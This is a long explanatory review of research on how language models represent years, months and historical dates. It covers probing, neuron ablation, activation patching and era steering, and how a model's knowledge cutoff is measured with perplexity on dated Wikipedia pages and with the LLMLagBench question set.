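The theory also explains why probes do so well on years. For an open timeline with σ = 0.5, the slowest wave alone predicts the year with an R² of about 0.92. On a closed loop, the once-a-year pair of waves reaches only 6/π², or 0.61, because the probe's output has to jump from the end of the year back to the beginning. Adding the twice-a-year pair raises this to 0.76. Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, and the probe's error on its training years shrank with each added wave at about the rate they had predicted.

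### How well the theory fits language models

The proof is about static embeddings, for which the theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, though usually not their overall scale. To see whether it carries over to language models, Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted curves with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on prompts such as "In the year 1776", and found that the shapes agreed well.

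Some of the departures have clear causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which have an unusual number of Wikipedia articles. In static embeddings, "May" sits off the circle of months because the word is also a verb, and a static vector can't adjust to context. In Gemma it also starts off the circle, but after the words "The month of the year is" the distortion fades from layer to layer. Gemma also splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations for reasons unrelated to time.

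Storan and colleagues repeated the derivation for the months of the year using group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. In their Wikipedia sample, the four main dimensions of the month vectors matched the predicted waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after they shuffled the month labels. Their more general theory also covers symmetries other than a cycle. They used it to derive the circle of fifths from the chords in Bach's chorales, and to predict patterns that they then found in Mistral Large 2's activations for the positions of stars in the sky. They state that their theorems are about word embeddings and that applying them to activations rests on an empirical premise.

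*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that attention, averaged over a whole corpus, correlates strongly with word co-occurrence. If so, word counts enter a language model through its attention layers as well as through the vectors it starts from, which is part of why the premise might hold.

If dot products depend only on the interval between years, the squared distance between successive years is always 2C(0) − 2C(1), whether in 1905 or 1995. But Modell and colleagues found that the distances in GPT-2 are far from equal. GPT-2's training text may distinguish recent years more finely than Wikipedia does, or its layers may stretch that part of the curve, and neither study separates these explanations. At least for this model, the theory explains the order of the years and the general shape of the curve but not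 the distances along it.

A model does not necessarily compute with a shape that word statistics predict. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to add days and months. But in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) find that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary base-10 numbers and converts the sum back to the circle in late layers.

### The calendar survives without pairs of months

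If the loop came only from months that appear side by side, as in "January and February", it should disappear when those pairs are removed. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In the calculation, they set every month-month entry of M to 0, the value for pairs that co-occur as often as expected by chance, and left the rest of the matrix unchanged. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

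The months still formed a circle in the right order, in a plot whose axes were chosen without using May. The dot products between month vectors were also close to the original co-occurrences, which had been removed from the calculation.

This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" more with August, so the time of year affects thousands of entries outside the deleted block. The block has only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. Vectors with as many dimensions as words would have to reproduce its zeros exactly, but vectors with 1,000 dimensions can keep only the broad patterns, including the seasonal one, which fills in the missing values.

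A smaller version of the test, using only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, also recovered the circle. The circle did not appear when the seasonal words were replaced with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". So the circle comes from a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects word use across the vocabulary. By analogy, a person's era should affect which words occur near their name, even if no sentence gives a date.

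### Static vectors and the deaths of historical figures

In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz tested how much of the probe results such associations can reproduce. Barenholtz used the historical figures from the 2023 data and the same training and test split, but replaced each Llama-2 activation with the average of the static vectors for the words in the name. Ridge probes on three public sets of embeddings predicted year of death with an R² of 0.42 (Word2Vec), 0.50 (GloVe) and 0.57 (fastText), compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-2.

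These scores don't exceed the floor of about 0.60 that Garg's comparison implies for short letter and word sequences. Averaging is crude because every William in history shares the same vector for "William". Barenholtz therefore added entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. Training fits each vector to predict which articles are connected to its own and which words appear around links to it. The vector is still fixed, but it represents one particular person.

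Entity vectors exist for 63% of the people. The table compares the methods on that group, except in the last column, which comes from a separate test on whole periods.

| Representation | R² | Median error (years) | Correlation within centuries | R², period held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.54 | 175 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.80 | 109 | 0.14 | −0.27 |
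| Pythia 2.8B | 0.74 | 124 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.82 | 84 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The entity vectors match Llama-2 7B's R² to within sampling error. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison favours the vectors in two ways. They come with the person already identified, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the person from "William" and a surname. They also derive from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset, and the words around a link may well include years. The result still shows that fixed associations can produce nearly the whole score once the person is identified.

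In Llama-2, the vector of a name's last token yields an R² of only 0.31 before the first attention step. Averaging the input vectors of all the name's tokens yields 0.52, about as much as static embeddings. The full model reaches 0.78 on all the figures, so most of the gain comes from processing the name in context. Identifying the person and retrieving that person's associations would be enough to produce this gain, but the experiment doesn't prove that the model does this.

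Barenholtz also tested for overlap between the two kinds of vector by fitting a linear map from static word vectors to Llama-2 activations, subtracting the part of each activation that the map predicted, and training a new probe on the rest. R² fell from 0.78 to about 0.3, while subtracting an equal amount of variation along random directions made almost no difference. Much of the information the original probe uses is therefore also present in the static vectors.

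### Within centuries and outside the training range

The correlations within centuries are low for every method. Barenholtz subtracted each century's average from both the predicted and the true years, then correlated what remained. The correlation for Llama-2 was 0.12, so its probe hardly helps to decide which of two people from the same century died first.

The overall R² can be high despite this because the deaths span nearly 2,800 years. Predicting the average death year of each person's true century gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding. A new probe, trained after removing everything that a linear map could predict from the century, still reached only 0.13. The weak result therefore does not seem to arise just because small differences have little effect when a probe is fitted to three millennia.

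The result concerns people, whose dates the model has to infer from a name. It does not extend to years written as numbers, which GPT-2 represents in almost perfect order.

For the last column of the table, Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods with roughly equal numbers of people, removed one period at a time from the probe's training data, and tested the probe on the omitted period. All the static vectors scored below zero. Pythia and Llama-2 scored above zero, but far below their usual scores.

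Llama-2's median error was between 97 and 133 years for the three middle periods, close to the 101 years it has when test names come from all periods. The error rose to 509 years for the earliest period and 337 years for the latest, which runs from 1815 on. So the probe can fill a gap in the timeline, as in the 2023 checks, but it fails to extend the timeline beyond its ends.

This test also shows the clearest difference between Llama-2 and the static vectors. On randomly chosen names, Llama-2 and the entity vectors are about equal, but with whole periods missing, Llama-2 has an R² of 0.19 and the entity vectors −0.27. Llama-2's activations evidently change with time somewhat more regularly than fixed associations do, although 0.19 is still poor for a supposed timeline.

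### The dispute over the phrase "world model"

Gurnee and Tegmark took their results as evidence that language models learn more than surface correlations, and called the representations of space and time "the basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz treats static embeddings as a concrete form of those surface correlations. Static embeddings pass much of the same test, including generalizing to unseen names, so passing it can't show that a model has learned more than surface correlations. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack world models.

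Barenholtz's comparison covers historical figures but not artworks or news headlines, and the artworks offer the best defense of Gurnee and Tegmark. They span only 70 years, so a probe can't score well on them just by sorting works into centuries. The probe on Llama-2 70B did score well, with an error of about seven years if the works are evenly spread over that period, and Garg's surface cues explain little of that performance. Weak ordering within centuries may therefore be specific to historical figures from earlier periods, about whom the training text says less. However, static vectors for the names of bands and directors could carry a good deal of information about their era. Until someone runs that comparison, the artworks are strong evidence against an explanation based on surface wording, but not against one based on word associations.

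Barenholtz also didn't probe any model larger than Llama-2 7B. The comparison doesn't cover the single neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark reported, and it can't address causal interventions.

A more fundamental reply is that a representation can reflect both word statistics and the world. Karkada and colleagues argue that months form a circle because the seasons affect what people write about, and that the embedding recovers the time of year even after the direct evidence is gone. They describe such results as a form of perceptual grounding acquired from text alone. If models learn facts about time through word statistics, then tracing a representation back to those statistics doesn't show that it is superficial.

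A sceptic can accept that whole argument and still object to saying that a table of fixed vectors, which computes nothing, has the ingredients of a world model. The phrase would then no longer identify anything special about language models. Barenholtz's own criterion is that a map or timeline should order items within a group and place one group relative to distant ones. No representation did either well on the deaths of historical figures.

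This evidence favours the sceptics on historical figures, because associations with an era explain most of what the probes found. The question remains open for artworks. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. The months form a calendar in both kinds of vector, but readers may differ on whether to call that a model of the world.

Barenholtz proposes tests that would separate the two readings, such as items whose real date conflicts with the words that surround them. For example, a novel published in 2015 and set in 1560 is associated largely with the sixteenth century, so a probe that still dated its publication correctly would be using more than the era of the vocabulary. Interventions on activations provide another kind of evidence because they test whether changing a date affects later computation, which a static vector doesn't have.

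## Changing activations to test whether the model uses them

If a model gives a different year after a researcher changes one of its activations, the model probably uses a stored date. But the change may have affected something other than a date if the model also names a different person or writes like someone from another century.

### One neuron and three works

Gurnee and Tegmark ran a small test of this kind in Llama-2 7B. Each MLP part of the model contains thousands of neurons. Roughly, a neuron computes one number from the activation, then adds a fixed vector scaled by that number back into the activation. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a time probe. One they found was L19.3610 (neuron 3610 in layer 19). The projection of the art activations onto its weights has a correlation of 0.77 with the release date.

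They then gave the model the title and creator of a work, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next digit decides the decade. They fixed the neuron's value at every token, tried a range of values, and recorded the probabilities of the five likeliest next tokens. For a famous song, film and book, changing this value alone changed the model's prediction. They ran the same test on nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

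This shows that the neuron can influence which decade the model names. Three works are too few to tell how often it does, or how much it contributes when its value isn't changed. The neuron might just make certain digits more likely after "19". Ruling this out would require asking about something else that depends on the date, such as who was president when the song came out.

In a separate test, they fixed the neuron at 0 while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten tokens whose loss rose most. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. The largest rise was 1.08, on the exclamation mark in the album title "Louder!", meaning that its probability fell to about a third of its previous value. Only two of the ten tokens were digits of a year, with rises of 0.91 and 0.87. Most of the others were in song or album titles.

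A second time neuron, L18.9387, had a stronger effect. Its largest rise was 2.25, but none of the ten tokens on its list was part of a year. A neuron Gurnee and Tegmark selected for geography had two year digits on its list, with rises of 1.63 and 1.07, both in sentences about European football. A model may well use the era to guess an album's title, but a neuron for pop records would produce much the same list. The ablations therefore show that these neurons matter for some predictions, but not that their role is to represent time.

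### Moving a birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, changed a model's representation of a date more directly. They asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people. They then used partial least squares, a regression method, to find the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the model's answers. Seven directions predicted those answers with an R² of 0.91.

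They took people they had not used in the fit, added multiples of one direction at a time to the activation, and asked the model for the birth year again. The table gives some of the answers for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902. The strengths they tried ranged from −1 to 1.

| Strength | First direction | Fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
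| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

The rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the birth year was 0.91 for the first direction and 0.98 for the fifth, but 0.39 for the sixth. So the edit moves the date, usually the right way, but not by a fixed number of years per step.

Here too, the edit might act on the digits of the answer rather than on a date that the model uses elsewhere. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) provides some evidence against this. It uses yes-or-no questions comparing the birth or death years of two people, which the unmodified model answered correctly about 75% of the time. The paper reports that interventions on the birth-year and death-year directions affected these answers too. A preference for certain digits wouldn't explain this, because the answers contain no digits.

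### How a year selects a football club

Users often include a date in a prompt and want the fact that was true at the time. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so a model that completes "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has to choose between two clubs it associates with him. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) traced how the year determines which club the model names.

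The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The facts came from TempLAMA, a set of questions built from Wikidata about the years 2010 to 2020. The study included a fact only if its answer changed over time and the model got at least two different answers right. Each question followed five completed examples about other people, years and relations.

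Their first method, attention knockout, prevents one position in the text from reading another. If the probability of "Real Madrid" falls when "Ronaldo" can't read "2010", then the prediction depended on that connection. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time and tested three readers of the year:

- **The name.** Blocking "Cristiano Ronaldo" from reading "2010" lowered the probability of the right answer in the early to middle layers.
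- **The verb.** Blocking "played" had little effect in any layer.
- **The last word.** Blocking "for", where the model produces its answer, had little effect in the earliest layers but lowered the probability from the middle layers onwards.

So information about the year reaches the answer by two routes. One goes from the year to the name and then to the last word, and the other goes directly from the year to the last word.

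Niwa and colleagues used activation patching to test how the year in a prompt affects the model's representation of a name. They ran the prompt with 2010 and saved the activation at the last token of "Cristiano Ronaldo". Then they ran it with 2020 and replaced the activation at the same token and layer with the saved one. The prompt still contained 2020, so any shift towards Real Madrid had to come from the patched activation.

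In all four models, the patch raised the logit (the score a model gives a token before converting it into a probability) of the 2010 answer and lowered that of the 2020 answer. The logits of any answers for other years hardly changed on average. The effect was largest in the middle layers. The patch therefore shifted the models selectively toward the 2010 answer, but this doesn't yet show whether the activation contains "2010" as a date or something more like "Ronaldo as of 2010".

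### Is the change the same for everyone?

If a model had one time direction, and a year in the prompt moved every name along it, then going from 2020 to 2010 would change all names in the same way:

activation(Ronaldo, 2010) ≈ activation(Ronaldo, 2020) + offset(2020 → 2010)

The offset would contain nothing about Ronaldo, so Niwa and colleagues estimated it by averaging the difference over other subjects with the same pair of years. They then compared two versions of the 2020 run, one where the name had its true 2010 activation and one where it had its 2020 activation plus the offset. In both, they blocked every later position from reading the year, so that the year could affect the answer only through the name's activation.

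They measured the result as recovery, the share of the gap between the two years that the intervention closes. For example, Real Madrid's score was 3 above Juventus's in the 2010 run and 2 below it in the 2020 run, a gap of 5. At the layer where the two versions differed most, the intervention moved the difference from −2 to 0, a recovery of 2/5, or 0.4.

| Model | True 2010-type activation | Shared offset |
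|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 8B | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The shared offset reproduces at most about a quarter of the effect, and none of it in the DeepSeek model. This counts against the idea that a year works by moving every name along one time direction. The test was even generous to that idea, because each pair of years could have an offset of its own, pointing anywhere. (A noisy average would also lower the recovery, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.)

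The result makes sense because changing the year from 2020 to 2010 must shift the model's answer towards Real Madrid for Ronaldo but towards some other club for another player. Adding the same vector to every name is poorly suited to producing these different shifts.

This result doesn't contradict the probing results, because a probe can read a shared time component that has little effect on which answer the model chooses. The probes also read a date that the model associates with a name, such as the year of a song, while here the prompt supplies the year. For another task, choosing the verb tense that fits a year, van Adrichem and colleagues do report a one-dimensional subspace.

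### From the year to the answer

The model still has to extract the right club from the name at the last word of the prompt. It does this through attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention part, which each have their own pattern of which positions to read. When Niwa and colleagues replaced "played for" with another relation of the same length, the heads that read the name changed considerably. Changing only the year affected them much less.

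They then selected the 10% of heads whose reading of the name depended most on the relation, and removed what these heads carried from the name to the last word. This changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for randomly chosen heads of similar strength. Removing the heads most sensitive to the year changed it in only 2% to 5%. So between the name and the last word, the year alters what the name's activation contains, and the relation determines which heads read it.

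To test the direct route, they took the difference between what the attention heads carry to the last word from "2010" and from "2020", and added it at the last word of the 2020 run. This closed 37% to 49% of the gap, but only 1% or less when they held the MLP outputs at that position fixed. The attention heads therefore deliver a signal about the year that doesn't yet favour any club, and the MLPs turn it into a preference, mostly in the upper layers.

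That signal can't be specific to Ronaldo, because the model processes text from left to right and his name comes after "2010". The direct route must start from a general representation of the year, which the MLP parts combine with the information about the person and the relation already present at the last word. A shared code for years may therefore matter here, even though it explains little of the change in the name.

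Niwa and colleagues also let only one route at a time read the year. The sum of the two gains was within 5% of the gain from using both routes in three models, and 7% below it in the DeepSeek model. Together the routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's full effect. Among prompts where at least one route helped, both helped in 73% to 82%, or in 42% to 66% under a stricter threshold.

How much each route contributes depends on the type of fact. For political offices, the route through the name supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain. For sports teams it supplied only 20% to 46%, so the Ronaldo prompt probably relies more on the direct route. Weakening the route through the name didn't strengthen the direct route, so the direct route doesn't seem to have compensated for the loss and masked the importance of the name.

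These results hold for English prompts that put the year first, and for facts the model already answers correctly. The model's representation of a name can only include information from a year that comes before it, so the route through the name would be unavailable if the year came at the end of the sentence. Niwa and colleagues did not test other word orders, or models with fewer than 7 billion or more than 8 billion parameters.

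### Attention heads for time-specific facts

In an earlier study, *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025), Park, Yoon and colleagues looked for individual heads that handle such facts in the chat version of Llama-2 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B Chat and the smaller Phi-3 mini. They estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the right answer for prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was", and kept only the important connections. They did the same for facts that don't change, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit.

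In Llama-2, two heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 18, appeared in almost all the networks for dated facts and in none of those for constant facts. Park and colleagues call them temporal heads, and found one in each of the other two models. The heads also appeared, though less strongly, when the prompt said "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" instead of "In 2004". They did not appear for Roman numerals or the number of sides of a triangle, so they don't simply respond to numbers.

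The experiment tests what the heads do by setting their output to zero. For dated facts, the score is the probability of the right answer among all the answers for that subject over the years, such as all the presidents of one country. The last column gives F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, on general quiz questions from TriviaQA.

| Model | Dated facts, before → after | Constant facts, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after |
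|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B Chat | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The side effects are small, and the average score drops most on dated facts in every model. But the drop varies widely between subjects. In Llama-2, about half of the total drop comes from questions about the most popular film of each year, where the score fell from 23.1 to 9.4. The score for presidents fell from 80.7 to 75.6, and the score for athletes' teams fell only from 41.9 to 40.0.

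Nearly all of Phi-3's drop, which appears to be the largest, comes from national defence budgets, where its score fell from 73.7 to 11.5. Without that category, its average falls from 29.1 to 28.4. The starting score of 73.7 is also odd, since the two larger models scored 13.5 and 11.5 on the same budgets. Guessing among the eleven different yearly figures would score about 9. Phi-3's result is therefore weak evidence for a temporal head.

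For Llama-2 and Qwen 1.5, the evidence supports the claim that the heads help select the right answer for a year, but not that they are where time is stored, because the models keep most of their score without them. This fits the later finding that information about the year reaches the answer by two routes and through many components.

Park and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers. They took a temporal head's value at the year in prompts the model answered well, such as one about the president of South Korea in 2009. They multiplied this value by 1, 3 or 6 and added it at the year in a prompt the model got wrong. In their example, Llama-2 changed its answer for the president of Russia in 2009 from Vladimir Putin to the correct answer, Dmitry Medvedev. Of the heads they tried in Llama-2, the one in layer 18 worked most often. In Qwen 1.5, the method also worked best on the temporal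 head, but it had little effect in Phi-3.

The edit probably changes a fact by giving more weight to a year already in the prompt, rather than by moving a date from one prompt into another. If both prompts begin with "In 2009", the head computes the same value at that point in both, because it can't attend to the words that follow. Adding the value once doubles the signal, and adding it six times makes it seven times as strong.

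### Steering between historical eras

An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, tried to shift models from one historical era to another. They tested the base and post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 14B and the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They divided English and Chinese history into four eras. The English eras are "Old" (450–1150), "Middle" (1150–1500), "Early Modern" (1500–1700) and "Modern" (1700 to the present).

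To get a vector for an era, they told the model to answer as someone living then, and gave it 15 tasks such as describing the preparations for a long journey. They averaged the activations and subtracted the average for the same tasks in the modern era. A second method mixed in activations from real historical texts. Two further methods fitted a smooth curve through the vectors for the eras, which also gives vectors for the times between them. They then steered the model with

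h′ = h + λ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where h is the activation, v is the era's vector, and λ is between 0.05 and 0.15. The addition is thus 5% to 15% as long as the activation itself.

Steering visibly changed the model's style. When asked how to live a good life, the base Qwen model steered towards Early Modern English began its answer with "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". On texts that were not used to build the vectors, steering towards the text's own era generally gave lower perplexity than steering towards a different era.

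The vectors also encode language. An Old English vector made the model answer a Chinese prompt in Old English, and an Old Chinese vector made it answer an English prompt in Classical Chinese. One sample that An and colleagues list as an Old English vector applied to an English prompt is also in Chinese. They interpret the switch as a sign that time and language share one representation. A simpler reading is that the Old English vector largely encodes writing in Old English.

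To test knowledge, they asked questions such as "Who are famous philosophers?" and dated every person or thing in the answer. The future leakage rate is the share that comes from after the target era, so naming Kant would count as leakage for the Old era. The precision rate is the share from that era or earlier. For the base Qwen model, the best method had leakage of 0.26 and precision of 0.61, compared with 0.34 and 0.36 for the simplest method. The standard deviations were between 0.32 and 0.37, larger than the difference between the two methods on either measure. In Llama and Gemma, the simplest method did best on both measures.

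Even the best of these results leaves a good deal of modern knowledge in the answers. It is also hard to say how much the steering removed, because the tables compare the methods with each other and not with an unsteered model judged by the same historical era. None of the sample questions asks for a year, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's date moved. (Other researchers have used prompts and weight edits to change the year a model treats as the present.)

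An and colleagues tried to separate knowledge from style. They collected versions of the same sentence, such as "Time waits for no one", in the language of each era. They used these to find the main directions that distinguish old from modern wording, then removed those directions from the steering vector. If the vector worked only through style, removing them should increase leakage.

The method that worked best for the base Qwen model reduced leakage slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17, but in Gemma it increased leakage from 0.28 to 0.36. For the oldest era, leakage rose noticeably after the style was removed. An and colleagues conclude that they can't fully separate a text's era from its style. The small drop in Qwen is also inconclusive, because the procedure removes only the strongest style directions, and the remaining vector may still contain enough old wording to steer the model towards old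 topics.

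## Where training data ends and what models say about it

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to use a model's behaviour to estimate where the data ends. They can measure how well the model predicts text from different dates, or ask it about dated events and find the point where correct answers stop. These estimates often differ from the date in the developer's documentation and from the date the model gives when a user asks.

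### Perplexity on dated versions of the same page

Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages and downloaded each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each model, they computed the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every version. They dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values in each month, since a page may briefly turn into a redirect, and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's monthly averages:

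relative perplexity = (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

The month that scores 0 is the effective cutoff. The same pages appear in every month, so differences between months come from edits, not changes of topic. The minimum isn't always sharp, and Cheng and colleagues recommend reading the curve as a distribution over dates.

News articles have no monthly versions, so one study used 500 different New York Times articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020 and looked for the point where perplexity starts to rise. In models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity rose in early 2020, as expected.

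The Wikipedia results were less tidy.

| Models | End of web data | Wikipedia copy the developers added | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | 2020 | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | 2020 | August 2022 | between 2017 and 2020 |
| FalconRW | February 2023 | none | about January 2020 |
| RedPajamas | January 2023 | March 2023 | mid-2019 |

RedPajamas predicts Wikipedia as it stood in 2019 better than the 2023 version that its developers deliberately included. Estimates of which version a model predicts best don't seem to depend on model size or the pages chosen. Pythia models from 460 million to 12 billion parameters predicted the same month's version best, and the results for LLaMA, RedPajamas and OLMo hardly changed with only 100 pages.

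The method measures which wording a model predicts best, which is not quite the same as which facts it has learned. RedPajamas may still answer some questions about 2022 correctly, because its training data included the 2023 copy. But when an old and a new version of a page conflict, the old one probably has more influence.

### Old pages in new crawls

To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data for near-copies of their Wikipedia pages. They retrieved the ten most similar documents for each page, kept those that differed from at least one monthly version of the page by less than 20% of their characters, and assigned each to the month whose version it matched best.

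Much of the old text came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that most developers use. Each release contains pages collected around a certain date, but many of those pages are old, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. A release from 2023 contains Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. In the RedPajamas data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents match versions from before 2023.

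Developers also try to delete repeated documents, but their filters miss many. The developers of C4, a dataset made from an April 2019 release of Common Crawl, kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage. Cheng and colleagues still found two documents in C4 that differ only in spaces and line breaks, and they found exact duplicates in RedPajamas. FalconRW's developers excluded everything on Wikipedia's own domain, but copies of Wikipedia pages on other domains remained.

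The most direct evidence comes from two versions of Pythia. One was trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and the other on a deduplicated Pile without the extra copies. The first version's perplexity has a sharp minimum in March 2020, while the second has no sharp minimum and an earlier effective cutoff. So deliberately repeating the newest copy of Wikipedia can outweigh the old copies, and careful deduplication can make a model's knowledge look older. The evidence for the other models is correlational, with perplexity lowest around the months that have the most copies.

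This kind of check requires open training data. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from the Allen Institute for AI, co-author Marc Marone says the team also ran the method on some closed models but could not verify the results.

### Questions about dated events

Question-based tests also work on closed models. For LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They then selected 1,713 by hand, about seven per week, keeping only questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. They wanted questions such as when the actor Adan Canto died. They rejected one about the winner of the 2021 Grand National because it came from an article published a year after the race.

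The model is instructed to write "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 then scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with two human annotators' scores (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some answers still earn points by luck. For example, a question about who won a tennis semi-final has only two possible answers.

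To find the cutoff, Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in order of date and apply PELT, an algorithm that divides a series into segments with different averages. It looks for the division with the lowest total cost, which for shifts in an average is typically

cost = sum of squared distances from each segment's average + β × number of change points

The penalty β stops the algorithm from splitting the series at every small fluctuation. For example, in an invented series of six monthly scores, 1.4, 1.4, 1.0, 1.0, 0 and 0, the squared distances add up to 2.08 without a split, 0.16 with one split after the fourth month, and 0 with splits after the second and fourth. The algorithm adds β for each split and chooses the lowest total. If β is 0.1, the totals are 2.08, 0.26 and 0.20, so it reports two change points. If β is 0.2, they are 2.08, 0.36 and 0.40, so it reports only the drop to 0 and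 not the smaller drop from 1.4 to 1.0.

### Why one model can have several change points

Claude Sonnet 4 has change points in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average score is 1.25 before the first, 0.93 between them and 0.05 after the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on text up to early 2023, then continued with a more limited selection of newer text.

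The model declined 28.7% of the questions in the first period, 46.8% in the second and 95.1% in the last. If a refusal scores 0, its average score on the questions it did answer was 1.75 in both the first period (1.25/0.713) and the second (0.93/0.532), so the whole decline in early 2023 comes from additional refusals. The model may have declined more often because it knew less about later events, or post-training may have made it more hesitant about recent dates. It isn't possible to tell which from the scores.

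A training stage particular to Claude Sonnet 4 is also hard to reconcile with the results for other companies' models, because at least 13 models from nine developers have a change point in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues do not explain this, but their questions may be part of the reason. With about 30 questions per month, one set of obscure events can lower scores temporarily and move a change point towards the dip. On their online leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash's monthly score fell from 1.46 in February 2023 to 0.68 in March, and was back at 1.36 in May. Claude Opus 4.5, whose data extends to 2025, fell from 1.71 to 1.11 and recovered to 1.54 over the same months. A temporary dip doesn't explain why many models' scores then stayed lower for the rest of the period.

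Another likely contributor is that people continue to write about events after they happen. Suppose an event gets 100 documents in its own month and 50 in each later month. When the training data ends, an event from ten months earlier has 100 + 10 × 50 = 600 documents, and an event from the last month has 100. Suppose also that a large model needs 100 documents to learn the answer to a question and a small model needs 300. The large model can then answer questions about events up to the end of the data, but the small one can't answer questions about events from the last four months, although both trained on the same text.

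In both Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, the smaller model has an earlier measured cutoff than the larger one, though their documented cutoffs are the same. Gemma 3's documented cutoff is August 2024, but the last change point is in May 2024 for the 27B model and January 2024 for the 4B model. Llama 3.1's documented cutoff is December 2023, but the last change point is in September 2023 for the 70B model and March 2023 for the 8B model. A change point therefore estimates when a particular model's usable knowledge falls off, and its training data may extend months further.

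### Documented, self-reported and measured dates

Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its cutoff. The table gives nine of the models they compared.

| Model | Documented | Self-reported | Change points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April 2023, August 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
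| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

Of the 23 models with a documented training cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date, and at least nine of those were off by a year or more. The other six gave the documented date.

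The self-reported date is earlier than the last change point in measured knowledge for 14 models, the same for two and later for seven. Four of those seven are Llama models, which repeat Meta's documented date although their scores collapse months before it. A user who trusts the self-reported date will therefore dismiss good answers more often than they rely on knowledge the model lacks.

The leaderboard also covers several models that came out after the original comparison. It gives no self-reported dates for them, so it can't show whether newer models still place their cutoff too early. It does show how differently knowledge can end:

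- **GPT-5**, documented to September 2024, scored 1.46 on events from June 2024, 0.91 on July and 0.51 on September. By December it was at 0.03.
- **Gemini 3 Pro**, documented to January 2025, still scored 1.57 on events from November 2024, then 0.63 on December and 0.14 on January.
- **Claude Opus 4.5**, documented to August 2025, scored 1.50 on events from December 2024, but only 0.21 on March 2025 and 0 on June.

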